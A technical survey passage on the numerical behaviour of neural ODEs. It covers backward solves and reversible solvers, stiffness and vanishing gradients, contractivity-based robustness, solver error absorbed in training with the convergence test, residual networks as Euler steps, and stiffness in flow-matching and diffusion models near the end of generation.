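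### Running a contracting flow backwards

If all gaps between solutions shrink by at least a factor of e^(ρT) forwards, they grow by at least the same factor backwards. Reversing dz/dt = −20 tanh z gives dz/dt = 20 tanh z, so solving the first equation backwards has every problem of the second. The forward solution that starts at 3 ends at 2.06 × 10⁻⁸. If the computed final state is too low by 3 × 10⁻⁸, solving backwards gives a starting value of −2.22 instead of 3.

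Rounding may even erase all information about the starting state from the computed final state. Under dz/dt = −40(z − 1), every start between −10 and 10 ends so close to 1 after one unit of time that double precision stores exactly 1. A solver run backward from this value stays at 1, because the velocity there is 0. The exact solutions never merge, unlike those of the leaky bucket, so the starting state is lost only through rounding.

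Sensitivity to small errors is a problem for the memory-saving training method of 2018, which solves the equation backwards to recover earlier states. In *ANODE*, Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019) tested how accurately a backward solve recovers the starting state. For dz/dt = −100z, they needed about 200,000 steps to solve forwards and back with an error of 1%. For dz/dt = −10,000z, they could not recover the start in double precision, because the final state is about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ and rounds to 0. For dz/dt = ReLU(Wz), with W a random 100 × 100 matrix, they needed 10,000 steps to recover the start to single precision. Scaling W down to a norm of about 1 made the backward solve practical.

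Gholami and colleagues also passed an image of a handwritten digit through a flow defined by one random convolution, then solved backwards to recover the image. The reconstruction looked nothing like the original with ReLU, leaky ReLU or softplus activations, and an adaptive solver did not help. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, training with the 2018 method reached lower accuracy than training with stored states, and with an adaptive solver it diverged during the first pass through the data. They attributed the poor training partly to these reconstruction errors and partly to a mismatch between the gradients of the continuous equation and those of the solver's discrete steps.

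Their remedy was *checkpointing*, storing some states and recomputing the rest forwards. ANODE keeps only the starting state of each block of the network. During the backward pass, it solves one block forwards again, keeps the intermediate states, computes the gradients and then frees the memory. A network with 10 blocks of 50 steps then needs about 60 stored states instead of 500. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*, store the state and length of every accepted step but discard the trial steps that an adaptive solver rejects. They report half the error rate of the 2018 method on image classification, in half the training time.

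A *reversible solver* avoids storing the path, because a program can undo each step by algebra. McCallum and Foster (2024), in *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs*, turn any one-step solver into a reversible one by keeping two copies of the state, y and z. If Ψ_h(z) is the change that the original solver computes over a step h, the new copies are

y′ = c·y + (1 − c)z + Ψ_h(z), z′ = z − Ψ_−h(y′),

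where c is a constant just below 1. Given y′ and z′, the second formula gives z, and then the first gives y. On a task of learning the equation for the density of a white dwarf star, training took 1.5 to 2.2 minutes, against 4.9 to 5.5 minutes for checkpointing with 22 times as much memory. With equal memory, checkpointing took more than four hours. On recordings of a real double pendulum, which is chaotic, the reversible solver was 2.9 times as fast with a sixteenth of the memory, and the final error was similar.

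Reversible solvers work poorly under strong contraction, though. On dz/dt = −kz, each step multiplies two combinations of the copies by factors whose product is c. One factor is the true decay, about 1 − hk, so the other is about c/(1 − hk). When hk exceeds 1 − c, the second factor exceeds 1 and the copies drift apart. With Euler's method and c = 0.99, steps must be shorter than 0.01/k, whereas ordinary Euler is stable for any step shorter than 2/k. Earlier reversible solvers were worse, because their computed solution of this equation did not decay at any step size. For strongly contracting models, storing states is still the safer choice.

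### Gradients that vanish in stiff models

Contraction can also make some gradients too small to learn from. Under dz/dt = −k(z − c) with k = 1,000, the state at t = 1 equals c to hundreds of decimal places. Its derivative with respect to c is 1, but its derivative with respect to k is practically 0. Training can therefore determine where the state settles but not how fast, unless some measurements fall within the first few thousandths of a time unit.

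*The Vanishing Gradient Problem for Stiff Neural Differential Equations* (Fronk and Petzold, 2025) analyses what this means for the solvers used on stiff equations. These solvers are *A-stable*, which means that decaying motion never grows in the computed solution, whatever the step length. On dy/dt = ky with negative k, a step of length h multiplies the state by a function R(x), where x = hk. For implicit Euler, R(x) = 1/(1 − x), and the gradient with respect to k is proportional to R′(x) = 1/(1 − x)², which is about 0.0001 at x = −100.

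They prove that no A-stable one-step method can avoid this decline. A-stability keeps |R| at or below 1 at every complex number with a negative real part, so for any negative x the bound holds throughout the disc of radius |x| centred at x. If a complex-differentiable function has absolute value at most 1 on a disc of radius r, its derivative at the centre has absolute value at most 1/r. So |R′(x)| is at most 1/|x|, and in most standard methods it falls as 1/x². Residual connections and normalisation, which are commonly used against vanishing gradients in deep networks, do not help.

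Fronk and Petzold conclude that stable solvers suppress these gradients, but their own formulas show that the gradients are small mainly because of the equation itself. The exact derivative is proportional to e^x, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at x = −100. Implicit Euler's gradient is also small there, but far larger than the exact one. The final state contains almost no information about k, and a larger gradient from a solver doesn't recover any.

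A neural ODE can become stiff during training even when the data come from a system that is not stiff. In *Structure-Preserving Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Stiff Systems*, Alvarez Loya, Serino and colleagues (2025) restrict the learned field to du/dt = Au + g(u), so that the linear term can contain the fast motion. By construction, the real parts of A's eigenvalues stay below a chosen limit, and in one version g is a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant L. Their solver treats the linear part exactly, so fast decay in that part no longer limits the step size. They used the method to learn a chemical reaction with timescales many orders of magnitude apart, after learning a change of coordinates that moved the stiffness into A.

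One bound on the error of a learned model grows as e^((‖A‖ + L)t). For a stiff model with ‖A‖ = 1,000, this bound is too large to be useful after a few hundredths of a time unit, even if A shrinks every error. Replacing ‖A‖ with μ(A) in the same argument would give a bound that shrinks whenever μ(A) + L is negative.

### Training models to contract

Several groups have tried to make neural ODEs robust by limiting the logarithmic norm during training. The method in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs* starts from a model trained in the usual way and finds the smallest change to A that brings the largest μ(DA) down to a target δ. It then holds A fixed and retrains the other layers. Training takes about twice as long as usual. The search takes seconds for a 64 × 64 matrix and minutes for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

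Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, add a training penalty that favours contraction. The field σ(Wx + b) is contracting if each diagonal entry of W is negative enough to outweigh the other entries in its row and column. The penalty applies this condition directly to the weights, so training doesn't need to compute the matrix of slopes. They test with *projected gradient descent*, an attack that takes several small steps instead of one. The table shows accuracy before and after each change, with the size of the attack in brackets.

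| Method | Images | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic norm limited to δ (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues) | Digits | 97.7% → 97.7% | 6.2% → 46.9% (0.12) |
| Same | CIFAR-10 | 74.6% → 76.2% | 32.1% → 47.3% (0.006) |
| Contraction penalty (Zakwan and colleagues) | Digits | 98% → 98% | 36% → 66% (0.03) |
| Same | Clothing | 88% → 88% | 11% → 26% (0.03) |

The table doesn't establish that a model can gain robustness without losing accuracy on ordinary digits. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues chose δ separately for each attack strength, so the model with 97.7% accuracy on ordinary digits may not be the one that reached 46.9% under attack. They also used single-step attacks, and stronger ones could reduce accuracy further.

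Zakwan and colleagues asked for very little contraction. Their flow lasts only 0.1 time units, so at the rate they chose, gaps between solutions need to shrink by less than a fifth, and the penalty doesn't guarantee even that. They tested whether the improvement came merely from gradients that are hard for an attacker to use. The new model's accuracy was 89% under attacks built against the ordinary model and 65% under attacks built against the new model itself, so its gradients were still useful to an attacker.

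A model can lose accuracy when its flow is not allowed to expand gaps between solutions at all. An example is dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), whose Jacobian, −AᵀDA, never has a positive logarithmic norm (D is the diagonal matrix of σ's derivatives). In the comparison by De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, this model reached 90.2% accuracy on ordinary digit images, against 97.7% for the unrestricted model, and 83.3% against 88.2% on clothing images. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was no lower. Under the strongest attack on the digit images it reached 43.7%, close to the 46.9% of the more flexible method.

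De Marinis, Murari and colleagues prove that their models can still approximate any continuous function if only the flow's Lipschitz constant or only the norms of the linear layers are limited. Limiting both also limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole model, so it can no longer approximate every continuous function. For example, a model with an overall Lipschitz constant of 5 can't approximate 10x. A classifier with such a limit must give similar outputs for two very similar images, even if they belong to different classes.

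The methods above adjust or penalise a model. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, build the guarantee into the form of the equation. They measure the distance between two states by the sum of the differences in their coordinates, or by the largest difference. With the largest difference, the logarithmic norm of A is the largest value, over all rows, of

the diagonal entry + the absolute values of the other entries in the row.

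They prove that a Lipschitz field never increases such a distance if and only if it has the form

f(x) = −γx + φ(x),

where φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ. One direction is simple, since the decay term lowers the logarithmic norm by γ and φ can raise it by at most γ. Any network with a known Lipschitz constant can therefore serve as φ, and ordinary training needs no penalty or correction. Checking the constant costs about as much as evaluating the network once.

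This construction excludes some well-behaved systems. In two dimensions, even after a linear change of coordinates, such a field can't rotate faster than it decays. The equations dx/dt = −x − 2y, dy/dt = 2x − y violate this restriction, although the Euclidean distance between any two states shrinks exponentially under them. Kuang and Lin have tested their construction only on two small problems, a flow in the plane learned from 20 pairs of points and a model of opinions in a network of four people, and they report no robustness figures.

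## When the numerical solver and the equation disagree

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem concerns the exact solution, but training adjusts the weights until the solver's output fits the data. The trained model is therefore a vector field together with a solver and its steps. Consider

dz/dt = −5z, z(0) = 1.

The equation x′ = −5x has Lipschitz constant 5, and its only solution from x(0) = 1 is e^(−5t), which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. An Euler step of length h multiplies the state by 1 − 5h, which is −1.5 for h = 0.5. After one, two and four steps the computed state is −1.5, 2.25 and 5.06, while the true values are 0.082, 0.0067 and 0.000045. The computed state grows in magnitude and changes sign at every step. Euler's method also breaks the rule that different solutions never meet, because one step takes starting values of 1 and 2 to −1.5 and −3, reversing their order.

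The computed path decays for steps below 0.4 and also keeps its sign for steps below 0.2. In general, an Euler step shorter than 1/L can't send two different states to the same place, because it moves them towards each other by less than the distance between them. Ehrhardt and colleagues similarly prove that, with small enough steps, the map computed by a second-order solver has a smooth inverse, which the formula for probability densities requires. Their proof that such a model can learn a distribution is unusual because it accounts for the solver's error, but the amount of data it requires grows exponentially as the target error shrinks.

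### Training absorbs the solver's error

Suppose we sample the solution of dz/dt = −5z every 0.5 time units and fit the model dz/dt = wz, taking one Euler step from each sample to the next. Each sample is e^(−2.5) = 0.082 times the one before, so training gives 1 + 0.5w = 0.082, or w = −1.84. The Euler steps match every sample, but the learned decay rate is too small by a factor of 2.7. If we switch to an accurate solver, the model predicts that each sample is 0.40 times the one before instead of 0.082 times.

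Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, analyse this for the whole family of *Runge–Kutta* methods, which evaluate f one or more times per step. A method has order p if its error shrinks as h^p. Euler's method has order 1, the midpoint method (which evaluates f again halfway through a trial step) has order 2, and the popular RK4 has order 4 and needs four evaluations. For samples Δt apart from dz/dt = λz, an exact fit satisfies

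1 + wΔt + (wΔt)²/2! + … + (wΔt)^p/p! = e^(λΔt).

The left-hand side is the exponential series cut off after p + 1 terms, so w can't equal λ. The difference is at most a constant times Δt^p, plus whatever error the optimiser leaves. For λ = −5, the formula gives these learned rates:

| Solver used in training | Samples 0.5 apart | 0.1 apart | 0.05 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | −1.84 | −3.93 | −4.42 |
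| Midpoint | no exact fit | −5.38 | −5.07 |
| RK4 | no exact fit | −5.004 | −5.0002 |

A full network has more freedom than a single weight. When trained with coarse solver steps, it can learn functions that no flow can produce, such as swapping −1 and 1, and then fail to reproduce them when the steps are made finer.

### The convergence test

In one of the first clear demonstrations, *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020), Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues trained small tanh networks to predict a pendulum one sample ahead, using a single step of Euler, midpoint or RK4. All three fitted the data well. Euler's method was inaccurate at that step size on the true pendulum equation, so the Euler-trained network must have learned to cancel the solver's error. At half the step size, the Euler-trained network drifted away from the true path, while the RK4-trained one stayed on it. Putting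 the Euler-trained network into a midpoint or RK4 solver raised its error by orders of magnitude. The midpoint-trained network became more accurate in an RK4 solver, at least for steps more than twice as long as those used in training.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues turned this into a test, adapted from the way numerical analysts check a new solver. It needs a trained model, the step Δt used in training, and some measured trajectories held out of training:

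1. Run the model from the start of a held-out trajectory with the training solver and step Δt. Average the distance between prediction and measurement over a subset of times, such as every ninth sample. Call the result Error(Δt).
2. Keep the weights fixed and repeat with other steps h, both longer and shorter. For Δt = 0.1, a suitable range is 0.001 to 10. Use only steps that land exactly on the chosen times.
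3. Repeat from several starting states and average.
4. Plot Error(h) against h. The model passes if the error levels off, as h shrinks, at a value similar to Error(Δt) or lower. It fails if the error dips at h = Δt and rises on both sides.

Another useful check is to swap in a more accurate solver, as Queiruga and colleagues did. The model with w = −1.84 fails this check. Its error at t = 0.5 is 0 with a step of 0.5, but rises to 0.21 with a step of 0.25 and approaches 0.32 as the step goes to zero.

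The threshold in step 4 is a matter of judgement, but Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that failures were obvious, with errors orders of magnitude larger at short steps. In their tests on a pendulum, a stiff version of the pendulum, a predator–prey model and a swirling fluid, the Euler-trained model always failed and the RK4-trained model always passed. For the pendulum, they also trained both models on samples 0.1 apart and ran them from new starting positions with steps of 0.001. The Euler-trained model soon left the true curves, while the RK4-trained one followed them.

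Krishnapriyan and colleagues found the same problem in SINDy, a method that fits a short formula, rather than a neural network, to estimated velocities. SINDy failed the test when it estimated each velocity by dividing the difference between two successive samples by the time between them, which is algebraically the same as taking an Euler step. It passed with a fourth-order estimate.

A pass shows that the model behaves like some differential equation, but not necessarily the one that produced the data. It also depends on how well the optimiser did. In the idealised analysis, a perfectly trained RK4 model has a dip at Δt too, and an optimisation error of 10⁻⁵ is enough to hide it. So a pass means that the solver's error is smaller than the other errors. The researchers left out extremely stiff systems and chaotic ones, where the distance between trajectories soon stops being informative.

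### The critical step size

Classifiers show the same effect. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (later published as *ResNet After All?*), Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020) trained neural ODEs with many different step sizes on two synthetic tasks and two image datasets. One synthetic task was to separate three nested rings of points, with the inner and outer rings in the same class. The other was to predict which of three valleys a rolling particle stops in.

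Accuracy measured with the training solver didn't depend clearly on the step size, so an ordinary evaluation would not reveal a problem. On the particle task, the computed trajectories crossed after training with steps of 1/8 but not after training with steps of 1/256. Models trained with coarse steps lost accuracy sharply when tested with a more accurate solver. Each dataset had a *critical step size*, and models trained with smaller steps kept about the same accuracy when tested with any solver at least as accurate as the training solver. The critical step size was larger for RK4 than for Euler's method. Adaptive solvers showed the same transition, with error tolerance in place of step size.

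Ott and colleagues proposed an algorithm that searches for the critical step during training. Every 50 iterations, it measures accuracy on one batch with the training solver (Euler, in their experiments) and again with a more accurate one (midpoint). If accuracy drops significantly, it shortens the step, and otherwise it lengthens the step cautiously. The table compares this algorithm with a grid search, which trains a separate model for each step size. It counts evaluations of f per training iteration and, for the grid search, lists the two tested step sizes nearest the critical step.

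| Dataset | Grid search: evaluations | Accuracy | Algorithm: evaluations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested rings | 65–129 | 99.2% | 100.5 | 98.9% |
| Three valleys | 33–65 | 79.0% | 43.3 | 76.5% |
| MNIST digits | 9–16 | 96.5% | 9.8 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 17–33 | 54.7% | 21.9 | 55.0% |

The algorithm roughly matches the grid search with less computation. The step size never settles, because the algorithm keeps lengthening the step until the network comes to depend on it, and then has to remove that dependence through training. The synthetic tasks needed more steps than the images did, which surprised the researchers.

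Accuracy is a coarser measure than trajectory error. Two solvers can take each input to noticeably different final states without changing its predicted class, so a classifier can pass the accuracy check but fail the convergence test.

### False damping and false growth

Solver error distorts oscillations systematically. For a frictionless oscillator, dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x, sampled every 0.1 time units, Euler's method makes the oscillations grow slightly at every step. A linear model trained with Euler's method compensates by learning an equation with friction. When an accurate solver is applied to that equation, the oscillation loses 27% of its amplitude in every cycle.

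RK4 errs in the other direction because it damps moderate oscillations. *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems* (Lu and Tsai, 2025) shows that a model can fit samples of a damped oscillation but learn one that grows, or even one that rotates the opposite way. For example, if a state rotates by 2.10 radians between samples while its amplitude falls by 14%, an RK4 model fits the samples exactly with an equation whose solution rotates by 2.00 radians and grows by 10.5%.

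That example has only about three samples per cycle. Krishnapriyan and colleagues' bound implies that closer samples reduce the error. Lu and Tsai's conclusion that shorter steps or a higher-order explicit solver don't, in general, fix the problem can also be right, because a smaller error can still give the learned damping the wrong sign if the system is close enough to frictionless. With ten samples per cycle, RK4 damps an oscillation by only about 0.04% per step, but if the system's real damping is weaker than that, the learned equation will still have a growing oscillation.

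Lu and Tsai recommend the *implicit midpoint method*, which uses the velocity at the midpoint between the old and new states and so has to solve an equation at every step. For linear systems, its computed solution decays if and only if the true one does, so a model trained on damped data will also be damped. The learned rates can still be wrong, and in the example with three samples per cycle, the learned damping is four times too strong.

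### Do current models pass?

Many neural simulators of physical systems still predict a change and add it to the current state, which amounts to an Euler step. In *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, Farenga and Manzoni (2026) tested the convergence of models trained this way on three small systems with known equations: a spinning rigid body, an oscillator that settles into a cycle, and a self-propelled particle moving among potential wells. They ran each trained model with Euler, Heun and RK4 solvers at step sizes from 0.0001 to well beyond the training step. The Euler-trained models were accurate only with Euler's method at the training step, whether they had learned to predict one sample ahead or many.

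Farenga and Manzoni explain why training on long predictions, a common way to try to make a model stable, doesn't help. If the data decay to rest, most of a long trajectory is close to zero, so any model whose computed path also decays fits nearly as well as the right one. As the trajectory gets longer, the training error increasingly measures only whether the solver's output decays. After such training, a model may look stable only because of the solver.

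The consequences showed up over longer times. The rigid body should conserve its energy, but the Euler-trained models lost about 15% of it by the end of a test twice as long as the training period. On the Lorenz system, whose trajectories should circle two unstable resting states forever, models trained with steps of 0.02 made one of these states stable, and the trajectories converged to it.

Their alternative, *velocity matching*, doesn't use a solver in training. It picks a random point on the straight line between two consecutive measurements and trains the network to output the line's slope at that point. This is flow matching, except that both endpoints come from the same measured trajectory. For dz/dt = −5z, it gives w = −4.80 with samples 0.1 apart and −4.95 with samples 0.05 apart, while Euler training gives −3.93 and −4.42. Halving the spacing divides the error by about four, compared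 with about two for Euler training, in line with their proof. These models passed the test because, as the step shrank, their error fell just as the true equation's did and then levelled off. They also kept the rigid body's energy nearly constant and reproduced the Lorenz attractor, and training them took about as much compute as one-step Euler prediction.

All the competing models in these experiments used Euler steps, so the results don't show that velocity matching beats training with RK4, which passed the earlier tests but needs four times as many evaluations per step as Euler. Farenga and Manzoni also leave noisy measurements largely unexplored, although noise can make velocities estimated from closely spaced samples inaccurate.

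Other recent papers report that the solver hardly matters. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* finds no significant difference in training between Euler, RK4 and an adaptive solver, and suggests that the system was simple enough for the errors to be negligible. *Learning Optical Flow Field via Neural Ordinary Differential Equation* (2025), which estimates motion between video frames, reports no significant change in accuracy across solvers. *INDEQS* (2026), which forecasts river discharge, finds a best step size for each solver, below which training takes longer with little or no gain. At the smallest steps, Euler and RK4 were about equally accurate. This agreement is expected below a critical step size, but it is weaker evidence than a convergence test, because a model trained separately with each solver can learn to compensate for that solver's error. Only switching solvers after training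 would reveal this.

*Recovering Physical Dynamics from Discrete Observations via Intrinsic Differential Consistency* (2026) presents a method for choosing step sizes when running a learned simulator, which has seen only a limited range of them. Its solver monitors how consistent the learned flow is with itself and takes the longest step that keeps the inconsistency below a tolerance, subject to a minimum length. A conventional adaptive solver's error estimate can be tiny even when f is unreliable.

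### Residual networks and their limiting equation

A residual network is what remains if we keep the Euler steps and drop the equation. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, ask how far a given network is from a flow. Their network has N layers,

x_(n+1) = x_n + f(x_n, θ_n)/N,

where θ_n holds the weights of layer n. To get an equation, choose a smooth field φ(x, s) that equals the layer's function f(x, θ_n) at each time s = n/N and fills in the times between. If φ has Lipschitz constant L, then the network's states and the solution of the equation are never further apart than

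(e^L − 1) C_N / (2NL).

C_N is the largest rate at which the velocity changes along a path, including changes in φ over time and changes caused by the state's motion. The bound adds up the errors of the steps. Each step of length 1/N has an error of at most C_N/(2N²), there are N steps, and the later motion can magnify each error by up to e^L. For dz/dt = −z starting from z = 1, both L and C_N are 1, so with ten layers the bound is 0.086, and the actual gap at the end is 0.019.

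The N in the denominator suggests that deep networks are close to their equations. But C_N depends on the weights, and if neighbouring layers differ, squeezing more of them into one unit of time makes φ change faster. Sander and colleagues give two examples in which C_N grows in proportion to N and cancels it:

- Let layer n output the number n. The network adds (N − 1)/2 to its input. The equation has velocity Ns and adds N/2. The gap is 1/2 at every depth.
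- Let the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and let each layer output the square of its weight. Every layer outputs 1, so the network adds 1 in total. If we fill in the weights along straight lines, they pass through 0 between layers, the average of their squares is 1/3, and the equation adds only 1/3. The gap is 2/3 at every depth, although the weights are bounded.

In the second example, interpolating the layers' outputs instead of their weights would give a constant velocity of 1 and no gap. The same network therefore matches one equation exactly and misses another by 2/3, so the equation behind a residual network isn't well defined unless neighbouring weights are close.

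Sander and colleagues prove that training can keep the weights of neighboring layers close in a network of N linear layers. If the initial weights are small and differ by at most a constant over N from one layer to the next, and the initial error is small enough, then the differences remain of order 1/N throughout training. As N grows, the weights approach a smooth function of depth and the network approaches a neural ODE. No such theorem covers the nonlinear networks used in practice. When Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer network to compute −x²/2, its trajectories crossed. For positive x this function reverses the order of its inputs, which a one-dimensional flow cannot do, so the network could not converge to one.

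They also tried to train a standard 101-layer image classifier while recovering its earlier states by running the layers backwards as Euler steps, which would save memory if the network were close to a flow. This failed, but the approach worked for very deep networks trained first with the same weights in every layer, which keeps C_N from growing with depth, and then with weights that could differ between layers.

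*Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* starts from an ideal continuous model and chooses the layers to suit it. It bounds the difference between the network's training objective and the ideal model's by a sum with one group of terms per layer, neglecting higher-order terms. Each group measures how far the network's states, gradients and adjoint are from satisfying their equations over that layer's time step, and the algorithm uses these measurements to decide where along the time axis to place layers.

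## Diffusion and flow-matching models near the end of generation

Training a flow-matching or diffusion model involves no solver, so the network can't learn to cancel a solver's error. But the vector field it is trained to match can become infinitely steep in x at the end of generation. For example, the velocity towards a single example x1 is (x1 − x)/(1 − t), and its slope in x grows without bound as t approaches 1.

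### The ideal field and the trained network

A flow-matching network learns the average velocity of the straight lines from noise to data that pass through each point. The exact average is the *ideal field*, which the trained network only approximates. Averaging the velocities (x1 − x)/(1 − t) gives

u(x, t) = (m(x, t) − x)/(1 − t),

where m(x, t) is the average end point of the lines through x at time t. For a finite set of equally likely examples and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, Boïté, Delon and Nadjahi (2026), in *Expected Batch Optimal Transport Plans and Consequences for Flow Matching*, give m explicitly. It is a weighted average of the examples, and the weight of example v is proportional to

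exp(−|x − tv|² / (2(1 − t)²)).

Diffusion models start from a process that gradually adds noise to real data. The network learns to estimate the noise in a noisy example, and this estimate defines a differential equation, the *probability-flow equation*, that carries pure noise back to data. Dividing a flow-matching state by t gives a data example plus noise of standard deviation (1 − t)/t, so both kinds of model are in the same situation as the noise approaches zero. Papers on diffusion usually put the data at t = 0, but here the data are always at t = 1.

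The ideal field for a training set would be useless for generating new images. Its flow carries almost every noise sample onto a training example, as Ruthotto and Treister (2026) explain in *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching*. Trained networks produce new images because they do not learn this field exactly, which researchers usually attribute to the smoothness of the network and to stopping training early.

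The learning problem is also unstable near t = 1. Moving one training example by ε changes the ideal field near it by ε/(1 − t), which is 100ε at t = 0.99. Ruthotto and Treister restore stability by penalising the field's derivatives of order k, and prove that this works uniformly up to t = 1 if 2k exceeds the number of coordinates and the examples are in general position. In one and two dimensions, the penalised flows matched the true distribution about as well as, or better than, good standard estimators. But for a small colour photograph with 3,072 coordinates, the theorem would require derivatives of order at least 1,537.

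### Two data points

The smallest example has two equally likely data points, −1 and 1, on a line. The two weights then combine into a tanh, and the ideal field is

u(x, t) = (tanh(tx/(1 − t)²) − x)/(1 − t).

Its slope at x = 0 is (t/(1 − t)² − 1)/(1 − t). This is negative until t = 0.38, so solutions near 0 first move closer together. After that they separate, and a tiny gap at 0 has grown by time t by a factor of

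(1 − t) exp(t²/(2(1 − t)²)).

The upward slope is confined to states within about (1 − t)²/t of 0, where the tanh has not yet levelled off.

| t | Slope at x = 0 | Growth of a tiny gap at 0 | Steep zone | Share of trajectories in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.82 | within 0.5 of 0 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 95 | 596 | within 0.05 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 0.9 | 890 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | within 0.011 | about 3 in 10¹⁹ |
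| 0.99 | about 990,000 | about 10²¹²⁶ | within 0.0001 | about 1 in 10²¹³⁰ |

Up to any time before 1, the slope is bounded, so the Picard–Lindelöf theorem gives exactly one solution from each start. Cont (2026), in *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations*, proves that in one dimension the probability-flow equation never changes the fraction of trajectories below a given one. The same holds here, so each solution can be computed from its starting percentile, which stays fixed. The solution from 0.1, the 54th percentile of the noise, is at 0.082 at t = 0.5, 0.76 at t = 0.9 and 0.976 at t = 0.99. The solution from 10⁻⁸ is at 0.34 at t = 0.9 and 0.93 at t = 0.99, while the one from −10⁻⁸ is at −0.34 and −0.93.

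As t approaches 1, every positive start goes to 1 and every negative start to −1. The start 0 stays at 0, which is not a data point, but a random draw has probability zero of being exactly 0. The final map therefore jumps at 0 and merges infinitely many starts into each data point, although no two solutions meet before t = 1. Boïté and colleagues prove more generally that, for any finite set of data points and Gaussian noise, solutions are unique before t = 1 and almost every start has a limit that is a data point. This divides the starts into cells, one for each data point.

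Euler's method does well here despite the infinite slope. Its last step always ends exactly on m, because the step's length equals the time remaining and cancels the division by 1 − t. One Euler step sends every start to 0, the average of the data. Two steps send x0 to tanh x0, so a start at 1 ends at 0.76. Four steps bring the same start to within 10⁻⁷ of 1. Boïté and colleagues prove that with n equal steps the average error falls roughly as exp(−3.6 n^(2/3)). The steepness does little harm because almost every trajectory leaves the steep zone long before the slope is large enough to cause serious error, as the last column of the table shows. Convergence is slower on more complicated data. With 100 random data points in 20 dimensions, the measured error was consistent with a decline of only 1/n.

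### Steepness in time and steepness in the state

A field can change abruptly with t, with x, or with both, and the consequences differ. *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) studies abrupt change with t. A noisy image there is α times the original plus σ times the noise, with α² + σ² = 1. Under common noise schedules, α falls from 1 at a steady rate as noise is added, so σ = √(1 − α²) initially grows like a square root, and its slope is infinite where the noise is zero.

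Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution. The best estimate of the noise in x, which an ideal network would output, is then σx. Its slope in x is σ, which never exceeds 1, but its slope in time is infinite at the data end. Yet no state moves, because the distribution never changes and the probability-flow velocity is zero at all times.

A network's output can change steeply with time without threatening uniqueness, since the Picard–Lindelöf theorem requires only continuity in t. The steepness can reduce accuracy, because a solver evaluates the network at only a few times and a smooth network fits sudden changes badly. Yang and colleagues measured this steepness in DDPM, a standard diffusion model, trained on photographs of faces. They varied the time given to the network while keeping the noisy picture fixed, and divided the change in output by the change in time. The ratio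 became extremely large near the data end.

Their remedy divides the 100 time steps nearest the data into equal groups and gives the network the same time value throughout each group. The network is then constant in time within a group and jumps between groups, and Carathéodory's theorem still applies to the resulting equation. With the same network, the remedy lowered the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models, from 6.88 to 4.22. A smaller network with the remedy scored 5.21. Penalising the slope in time helped only slightly, and changing the noise schedule gave unstable results.

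Yang and colleagues also added a small disturbance to the noisy image x, and the resulting error was 42% larger for DDPM than for their model. This tests sensitivity to x, which their remedy doesn't directly address, so the improvement is a side effect that their theorem doesn't predict.

Steepness in x is what the uniqueness theorem and Grönwall's inequality depend on. In one dimension, the slope of the ideal field is

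(t·V/(1 − t)² − 1)/(1 − t),

where V is the variance of the possible end points, given the current state. The field pushes solutions apart only where the outcome is still undecided. Once one example has nearly all the weight, V is close to 0 and the slope is about −1/(1 − t), so the field is still steep but pulls solutions together. Boïté and colleagues found that in higher dimensions the weights settle on a single example earlier.

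*Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* bounds the slope in x for a related model that forecasts time series and keeps a minimum amount of noise at both ends. The bound grows as the inverse fourth power of the noise's standard deviation, so halving the minimum noise makes the bound at the ends up to 16 times as large. A larger minimum makes the equation less stiff but blurs the forecast.

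### Stopping early

Most implementations avoid the end point by stopping at t = 1 − δ for some small δ. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, 2026) proves that the ideal field for a training set then has exactly one solution from every starting point. Stopping early leaves some noise. At t = 0.99, the state is an example scaled by 0.99 plus noise with standard deviation 0.01.

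Uniqueness up to 1 − δ is easy to get, but a useful bound on errors is not. Cont considers data within a distance R of the origin and a diffusion model that adds noise until its variance is T. If generation stops when the variance has fallen to δ, the network's errors grow by at most a factor of

√(T/δ) exp(R²(1/δ − 1/T)/2).

With R = T = 1, this bound is 285 for δ = 0.1 and 3 × 10²² for δ = 0.01. A sharper proof can't remove the exponential, because when the data are the two points −1 and 1, a small gap between solutions near x = 0 grows by a factor of √(δ/T) times the same exponential.

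This bound also assumes that the network's error is small at every state, which training doesn't ensure. The training loss weights each error by how often noisy data visit the state. In the two-point example, the density near x = 0 at t = 0.9 is about 10⁻¹⁷, so training examples almost never fall there and the loss barely constrains the network's velocity in that region. Typical trajectories don't go there either, but the bound has to cover one that does. Cont proves another bound that doesn't require a Lipschitz field, but it shrinks only logarithmically as the network's error decreases. Cont judges neither bound quantitatively useful at realistic training errors.

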